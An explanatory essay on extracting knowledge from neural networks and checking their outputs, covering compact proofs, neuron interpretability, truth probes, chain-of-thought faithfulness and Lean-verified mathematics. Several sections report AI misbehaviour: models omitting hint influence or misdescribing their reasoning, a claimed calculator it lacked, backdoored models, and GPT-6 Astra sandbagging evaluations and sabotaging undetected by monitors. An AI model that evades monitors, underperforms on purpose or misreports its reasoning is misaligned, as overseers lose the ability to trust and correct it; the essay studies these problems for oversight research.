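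The physicist Mario Krenn, also quoted by Newsroom America, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because he thinks physics should aim to understand everything from first principles, but he hopes that new tools, perhaps AI tools, will break such solutions into manageable pieces. Doctors, by contrast, already use some treatments without fully knowing how they work. Asimov Press gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug they have prescribed for about 70 years. They can rely on it because clinical trials have tested it, and people could come to rely on an unexplained rule if it were tested similarly.

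### When a rule contradicts theory

An extracted rule that conflicts with accepted theory may be an artifact of the data or the method, a special case that the full theory covers but its usual simplified form does not, or evidence of a gap in the theory. The following invented example shows how to tell these apart.

A physics department trains a network on thousands of pendulum timings from its teaching laboratory. Each record gives the length L of the string, the mass m of the steel ball at the end, and the period T, the time for one swing there and back. All the strings are about a metre long. The textbook formula is

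T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It doesn't contain the mass. The network predicts the periods better than this formula does, and symbolic regression extracts

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + 0.015 ∛m)

with m in kilograms. According to this rule, a one-kilogram ball takes 1.5% longer to swing than it should, or about three hundredths of a second more on a two-second swing.

The department starts with the easiest tests. When the analysts change only the mass in a record, the network's prediction shifts as the formula requires, so the network uses the mass. Five retrained networks yield the same term, but networks trained on records with the periods shuffled do not, so the term evidently comes from the data.

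Next, the physicists list possible explanations for it. The students may have measured only the length of the string, when the period depends on the distance from the pivot to the centre of the ball. The cube root makes this plausible, because the radius of a steel ball grows with the cube root of its mass, and is 3.1 centimetres at one kilogram. Alternatively, the students may have given the heavier balls a wider swing. The textbook formula is an approximation for small swings. A pendulum released at an angle θ, in radians, has a period longer than the formula predicts by a fraction of about θ²/16, which is 1.5% at 28 degrees. Finally, mass may really affect the period.

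All three explanations fit the records, so the physicists look for experiments where the explanations predict different results, as Macke and colleagues advise. The table shows how much the period of a one-kilogram ball should exceed the textbook value under each explanation, if the experimenters measure the string as the students did. The figures leave out small effects from the air and the ball's own rotation.

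| Experiment | Students left out the radius | Students used wide swings | Mass affects the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel ball, one-metre string, as in the records | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Wooden ball, same string and swing | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Steel ball, 25-centimetre string, same swing | 6.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Steel ball, one-metre string, swing of 5 degrees | 1.5% | under 0.1% | 1.5% |

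If the results match the first column of figures, the rule is an artifact of how the students measured. The physicists can replace it with T = 2π√((L + r)/g), the textbook formula with the correct length, where r is the ball's radius. The extracted rule was faithful to the network and recurred in every retrained copy. It would even have passed a test on another laboratory's records, if students there also used steel balls on metre-long strings and measured only the string. Changing the material or the length exposed the artifact because it broke the connection between the mass and the error.

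Results that match the second column would point to a special case. The mass would be a proxy for the angle of the swing, which the full theory of the pendulum already accounts for. The physicists would have learned that their records included swings too wide for the simple formula, but nothing new about pendulums.

Only the third column would suggest a gap in the theory, and even then the physicists shouldn't announce one yet. A period that depends on mass would mean that gravity accelerates heavy and light objects differently, and far more precise experiments have found no such difference. The physicists should look for a fourth explanation, repeat the experiment in a vacuum, and ask another laboratory to try it with its own equipment. If the effect persisted, they would need a new theory that predicts it and explains why the earlier experiments didn't detect it. A biologist with an unexpected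 rule about gene regulation would need less evidence to take it seriously, because the theory it contradicts has passed far fewer tests.

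## Using extracted knowledge to check a model's outputs

People who rely on a model may need to know different things about it. A doctor reading a scan wants to know whether the model's answer for that scan is right. The hospital that bought the model wants to know whether it will stay accurate for next year's patients. A regulator might want a proof that it is wrong on no more than a fixed share of possible inputs. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. For example, a biopsy can settle one patient's diagnosis but reveals almost nothing about the next patient's. Similarly, a proof that the model is right 95% of the time can't show whether today's scan is among the other 5%.

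Proofs are the hardest of these to get, but they show most clearly how much an extracted rule helps, because researchers can compare the proofs they can write with and without the rule.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, anyone can prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes too long when there are many inputs, so Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible inputs.

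All the networks use much the same method. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 40 gets nearly 12 times as much as 38. The network then outputs the number that gets most of the attention. The order of the numbers barely matters, since accuracy did not drop when the researchers deleted the part of the attention that depends on position.

A compact proof consists of a program and an argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number b, and the argument proves that any network of this design has an accuracy of at least the b computed from its weights. People write the argument only once, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The program can perform fewer operations by simplifying the network, but b must then be low enough to hold even if the omitted parts reduce accuracy as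 much as possible.

Because attention works as a weighted average, the network is right on (5, 12, 40, 9) if it is right on simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 12, 40, 9), where one number replaces both 5 and 12. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst about their order. The extracted method simplifies the check further. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the program can group them and check only the worst case in each group.

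| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers into worst cases | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring which quantities barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Grouping the small numbers lowers it much more, although the networks are just as accurate. The proofs in the bottom two rows are the same length, but one gives a higher guarantee because it uses the fact that some of the quantities the program adds together hardly change from one input to another.

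Gross and colleagues also compared networks whose proofs were equally long. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone, so a more faithful explanation tended to give a tighter bound. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. In a study first released as *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used this method to grade the rival explanations of networks that combine shuffles. Their own explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs.

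### Why small errors accumulate

The main obstacle to proofs about longer computations is the part of a network that looks like noise. Small leftover errors tend not to reinforce one another in practice, but a proof can rely on this only if somebody can explain why. Gross and colleagues replaced each of the matrices behind the attention scores with a simplified version. Each replacement was nearly exact, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. That worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

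The problem grows with depth. Suppose that a layer can stretch a difference in its input by at most a factor K, and that simplifying the layer adds an error of e. If ε is the largest possible error after the previous layer, the largest possible error after this one is

K × ε + e

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the proof has to allow for an error of 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. The actual error after ten layers might still be close to 0.01. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, but this would no longer be a proof.

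### How far proofs have scaled

The networks in this study had a single layer of attention and lacked the neurons that make up much of a normal transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended formal proof to such neurons in networks that do clock arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues had described what these neurons produce but not how they produce it. According to the 2024 paper, they do so by approximating an integral, the area under a curve.

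Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck and offers a general method. The method starts with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features, and then bounds the error layer by layer. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for individual layers of neurons, but its bound for the whole model is too loose to guarantee anything.

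Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. The researchers added a training penalty that pushes each neuron to depend on one feature at a time. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that all the features together recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. This makes the model easier to reason about, though all the features together recovered far less performance in the last layer than in the first.

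Other researchers have proved narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a three-link circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model. The proof covers a specified list of 1,280 prompts, and the researchers first had to remove some of the model's standard steps and replace parts of its attention with short programs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify facts about a model's attention, such as which parts of the input receive the most, for every input within a set distance of a chosen one.

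Besides the difficulty of scale, a proof of accuracy needs an exact definition of a right answer. If the task is to find the largest of four numbers, that definition fits in a line of code, so anyone could check the answers without a proof. Nobody can write such a definition for Alzheimer's disease in terms of DNA fragments in a blood sample, so there is no theorem to prove about real patients. Proof is most promising for problems where a right answer is easy to define but hard to find.

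### One main meaning per neuron

The hospital doesn't need proof that its model will remain correct on new patients, but it still has to worry about whatever nobody has explained in the model. An extracted rule can show where a model is likely to fail, as the bluish tint did at the seed bank. To predict that a model won't fail, people would need a complete or nearly complete account of how it works, so they could know that nothing else in it would change the answer.

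In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, whom Olah credited with the term "microscope AI", published an essay that made such an account seem more feasible. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had studied GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 307,200 neurons. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7%.

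Cammarata argues that many neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures because people described them badly. The best-known example, from an image network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Other neurons seem to start with one pattern and extend to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Another responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings, they turned out to be "pr" words.

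In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B in which about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with an older figure of 1.7%. The older figure apparently comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron in the older GPT-2 XL. *suerposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of these explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main meaning, with offshoots and some unexplained weak activity, and still fail that test.

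Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. His more important objection, which would hold even if the figures were right, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, the neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks.

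GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a list of what each neuron means on its own doesn't show what they do together. Gaps in the list also matter more when a computation uses many neurons. If a computation used 20 neurons, and people had an independent 70% chance of understanding each one, they would understand all 20 less than 0.1% of the time. At 90%, they would understand all 20 about 12% of the time. Cammarata's partial answer is that each neuron people understand limits what its neighbours could mean, so the work should get easier as it goes on.

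A compact proof would quantify Nanda's objection, because the program must use the worst case for everything that nobody has explained. By that measure, even a good account of a tiny network left a gap of 30 percentage points. Cammarata describes his essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come. His approach may well make particular faults easier to find, which doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

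### Reading what a model treats as true

The doctor may not need a complete account either, because she has only one answer to judge. A language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its activations contain the right one, and a probe might reveal the conflict.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe the difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner watches through a camera, and a thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's activations may well represent that the diamond is gone, and the owner wants a "reporter" that extracts this information for her. She can train one on cases where she knows the truth. But a reporter that outputs what a person watching the camera would believe fits those cases as well as a truthful one does. The two reporters give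 different answers only when the owner is wrong, and she has no correct labels for those cases.

Ordinary probes face this problem because they learn from labelled examples. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the simplest version, in which a researcher averages the activations over many examples of a concept and uses the average as the concept's direction. To do this with true and false statements, the researcher must use statements that people already know to be true or false.

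Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They take a yes-or-no question, write it out once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's activations for each. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", and training lowers the loss

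(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9, which contradict each other. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

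However, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many properties other than truth also minimize this loss. They randomly added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana" or "shed", to each question. A probe that calls "yes" true after "banana" and "no" true after "shed" is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. In their experiments, the method often produced a probe that detected the added word instead of the truth. When the text included an invented character's opinion, the probe tended to detect that opinion, which makes it very close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues feared.

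Probes trained on labelled answers have done better, even on questions harder than those they were trained on. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, but to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They trained probes on the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in score between the two contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probes. Of these tests, the one with harder questions is closest to the situation of a user who can label only easy questions. But the researchers created the errors by giving a little extra training to models that already had the correct knowledge, and probes could probably still detect that knowledge easily.

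Two studies from 2025 looked at errors that models make without such training. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations. On one large model the probes scored 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. A method that compares several answers to the same question scored 0.71 and needs more computation. The probes also picked out wrong answers to mathematical problems, although they had been trained only to detect made-up details. In *No Answer Needed*, Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used activations from before the model had begun to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted errors on other factual questions but did poorly on mathematics. This may be because a model can represent early on that it lacks a fact, but can't represent an arithmetic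 mistake it hasn't made yet.

Sparse features have done no better at detecting lies than at detecting other known concepts. Astral Codex Ten lists lie detection among the tasks where simpler methods generally matched or beat sparse features.

All these studies had to use questions whose answers the researchers knew, because they couldn't have scored the probes otherwise. Also, if a model has learned something false and represents it as true, even a perfect probe of the model's representations will label it true. Similarly, a network that detects pneumonia by recognising which hospital a scan came from may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

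### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A check flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 850 accepted answers, 40 (4.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers before the check. Flagging 150 answers at random would have left the error rate at about 10%, so the check identifies wrong answers better than chance.

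How people handle the 150 flagged answers matters as much. The model was right on 90 of them, or 60%. If a person replaces them with her own answers and is right half the time, she gets 75 right, and the total number of correct answers falls from 900 to 885. She improves on the model only if she gets more than 60% of the flagged questions right, which may be difficult when the model is better than she is. Otherwise, it makes more sense to order another test or leave those questions unanswered.

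The 40 remaining errors may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. If half of the wrong answers were about familiar topics and half about unfamiliar ones, a check that caught 90% of the first group and 30% of the second would still catch 60% overall, but 35 of the 40 missed errors would be about unfamiliar topics.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A person who sees how a model reached its answer might be able to check that answer. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting a model's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. They have run many experiments to test whether explanations help people do this, mostly with models that predict or classify. Language models that explain their own answers raise further problems.

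Seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its inputs and weights while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the workings of the two-input formula were better at working out what it would predict. But participants who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the formula was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

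In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. About 1,600 people judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The system was about as accurate as they were, so each could have made up for the other's mistakes. People did better with the system's help than alone, but they did no better when they saw explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence.

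Clinicians can have the same difficulty with a model that relies on a shortcut. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a map of the parts of the X-ray it relied on. The researchers also made deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. The maps showed that these models relied on irrelevant areas, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with maps, compared with 11.3 without them, and that difference could be due to chance. An analyst with time to study many maps might have noticed the pattern, but the clinicians were judging one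 patient at a time.

Explanations have helped people reject wrong answers when they made the answers quick to check. Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 participants for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the system highlighted its route, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

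Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people outperform both the model and their own unaided work only if it lets them verify the model's answer, and that most explanations don't. For example, an explanation might list the words that led a model to label a review positive, but the reader still has to read the review to decide whether the label is right.

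Two later experiments fit this argument. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), Julian Senoner, Simon Schallmoser and colleagues asked factory workers to look for defects in electronic products and radiologists to look for lesions in chest X-rays. Compared with people who saw only the model's prediction, those who also saw a map of the suspicious area performed 7.7 percentage points better in the factory and 4.7 points better in radiology. An expert can see whether the marked area contains a scratch, but in Jabbour and colleagues' study, no one could tell from a single spot on the X-ray why the patient couldn't breathe.

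Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the system alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do better when people outperformed the system and worse when the system outperformed people. Explanations from the system made no significant difference. A few kinds of explanation could still work, since this result averages over many kinds, but the losses are what one would expect if people often overrule a better system when it is right.

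Machine-only knowledge comes from models that are better than people, which makes their outputs harder for people to check. An extracted rule may still have an advantage over the explanations in most of these experiments, because people can test it beforehand and then apply it without the model. The ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study could do this with retinal features that help predict a patient's sex, but the researchers did not test whether the ophthalmologists could tell when the network was wrong.

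## Asking the model to state its reasoning

People can use a language model's explanation of its answer as a report of what the model computed or as an argument for the answer. Suppose a model says that a letter dated 1650 is a forgery, and explains that the letter mentions a street the town didn't build until 1720. This explanation is a faithful report only if the street is what led the model to its answer. Even if the model actually based its answer on the spelling, the explanation is still a good argument if its facts are true and the conclusion follows from them, and an archivist can check it against the town's records. A faithful report, such as "the wording resembles forgeries in my training data", might give the archivist nothing to check.

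Someone auditing the model needs the report. The archivist, who only wants to know whether the letter is genuine, can manage with the argument.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two computations running side by side. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95.

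When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, which people wrote about their own methods.

The researchers also tested their account by changing which features were active. The same last-digit features were active when the model worked out the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if those features supply the last digit.

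The model's explanation therefore misdescribed how it got 95, although carrying the one is a valid way to get that answer. In other cases, the researchers found that the written steps matched the computation. For example, the model did work out the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64. But when they asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. Anthropic asks whether a model's written steps are the ones it took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. Both happened in these examples, and a reader couldn't have told which was which from the text alone.

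### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Tracing a model's computation takes a lot of work, so researchers usually test its stated reasoning using only its inputs and outputs. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

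*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, who tested two reasoning models. These models write out long working before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of completeness.

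Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's training than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints suggesting that they had already given an answer (35.5%) and hints about the user's opinion (53.9%).

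Based on a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Final answers are also much shorter than the reasoning, so they may omit the hint along with most other details. Either way, people who read only the final answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

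These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also detects only failures to mention a hint. A model could mention every hint and still misdescribe the rest of its computation, as Claude did with addition.

Hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give different reasons each time. At least one set of reasons can't be what settled the answer. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

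### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

AI companies also use automated monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This doesn't require full faithfulness, because the reasoning can leave out a lot as long as any plans to misbehave still appear in it. In a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

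OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released the same day, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's safety documentation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

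OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading what a model writes.

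Design changes could leave less written reasoning to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can do more of its computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily alarmed by Astra itself.

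### Stating a rule learned in training

The reports so far concern single answers. People who extract knowledge usually want a general rule, and a model that could state the rules it had learned would save them a lot of work.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can state what it has inferred from its training data. They fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and a city that had only a code name. No single training example was enough to identify the city. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without being given the distances again. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write its definition, and models trained on single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. But the ability was unreliable,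 especially in smaller models and for complicated rules.

Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues found in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that models can also describe behaviour they have learned. They trained some models to prefer risky choices and others to write insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. The first group then described themselves as risk-seeking, and the second said their code was insecure. Some models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had one, but they couldn't normally name the trigger, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

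In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as apartments or loans, using a randomly chosen weight for each attribute. When asked for these weights as numbers, the models could report what they had learned with some accuracy. Further training made their reports more accurate, even for decisions the researchers had not taught them to make.

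These studies are good evidence that a model can sometimes state a rule that nobody told it. But the researchers chose every rule, and each one used familiar concepts, such as Paris, risk or the price of an apartment. Machine-only knowledge may not fit such concepts. Scientists would also have to test a rule that a model states, just as they would test an extracted one.

Claude's failure to describe its own addition also shows that a model can use a method without being able to state it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) compares models to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but struggle to explain the grammar. A model may be unable to describe its addition because it can add without representing how it adds, whereas it has to represent Paris to answer questions about it.

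In July 2026, Anthropic reported finding a distinct set of internal representations that a model can put into words. If a model can describe only some of its representations, people can learn about those by asking it questions, but they will need other methods, such as probes, to study the rest. Even a model that answers as accurately as it can might then leave out part of what produced its answer. Researchers would have to find out how much each skill depends on representations the model can't describe.

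### Proofs that a computer can check

These difficulties don't matter when people can check an argument without trusting its source. The clearest example is a mathematical proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to verify every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If the proof passes, the theorem is correct, even if no one understands how the model found the proof and the model describes its method falsely.

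Gross and colleagues' compact proofs became harder to write as the network grew, because they were about the network's accuracy. A Lean proof is about a single answer, so its difficulty doesn't depend on the size of the network that produced the answer.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" so that it includes every odd number. The statement is then trivially true, since any even number greater than 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept the proof, although the actual conjecture remains open. Readers also have to check that the proof doesn't add extra axioms or use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which leaves a gap.

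On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have one. If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 have no Lean version.

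| | With a Lean proof | Without a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of main results | about 42% | about 58% |
| Is the theorem correct? | Yes, if the formal statement matches the claim | Uncertain until experts have checked the argument |
| What experts must read to find out | The statement and its definitions | The whole proof |
| Is it new or important? | Experts have to judge | Experts have to judge |

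The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Readers can miss a wrong sign in a written proof, but the proof checker Lean rejects any step that depends on one.

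Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures are irrelevant to a result with a Lean proof, but readers have to judge the other results partly by the model's record, which is hard to do when the record lists mainly successes.

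Experts can't quickly read hundreds of manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It helped to formalise those proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

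### When the checked proof is a different proof

A model usually writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose as well as in Lean, and the two can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The faulty factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. The theorem was now certain, but the written proof was still wrong.

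Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One step in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5, and it uses a different calculation. The code therefore doesn't verify the step as written. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

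Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of all mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. *Unit* (2026) partly addresses this with a proof checker that helps people compare the steps of a formal proof with those of a detailed written one, though people still have to decide whether the two correspond.

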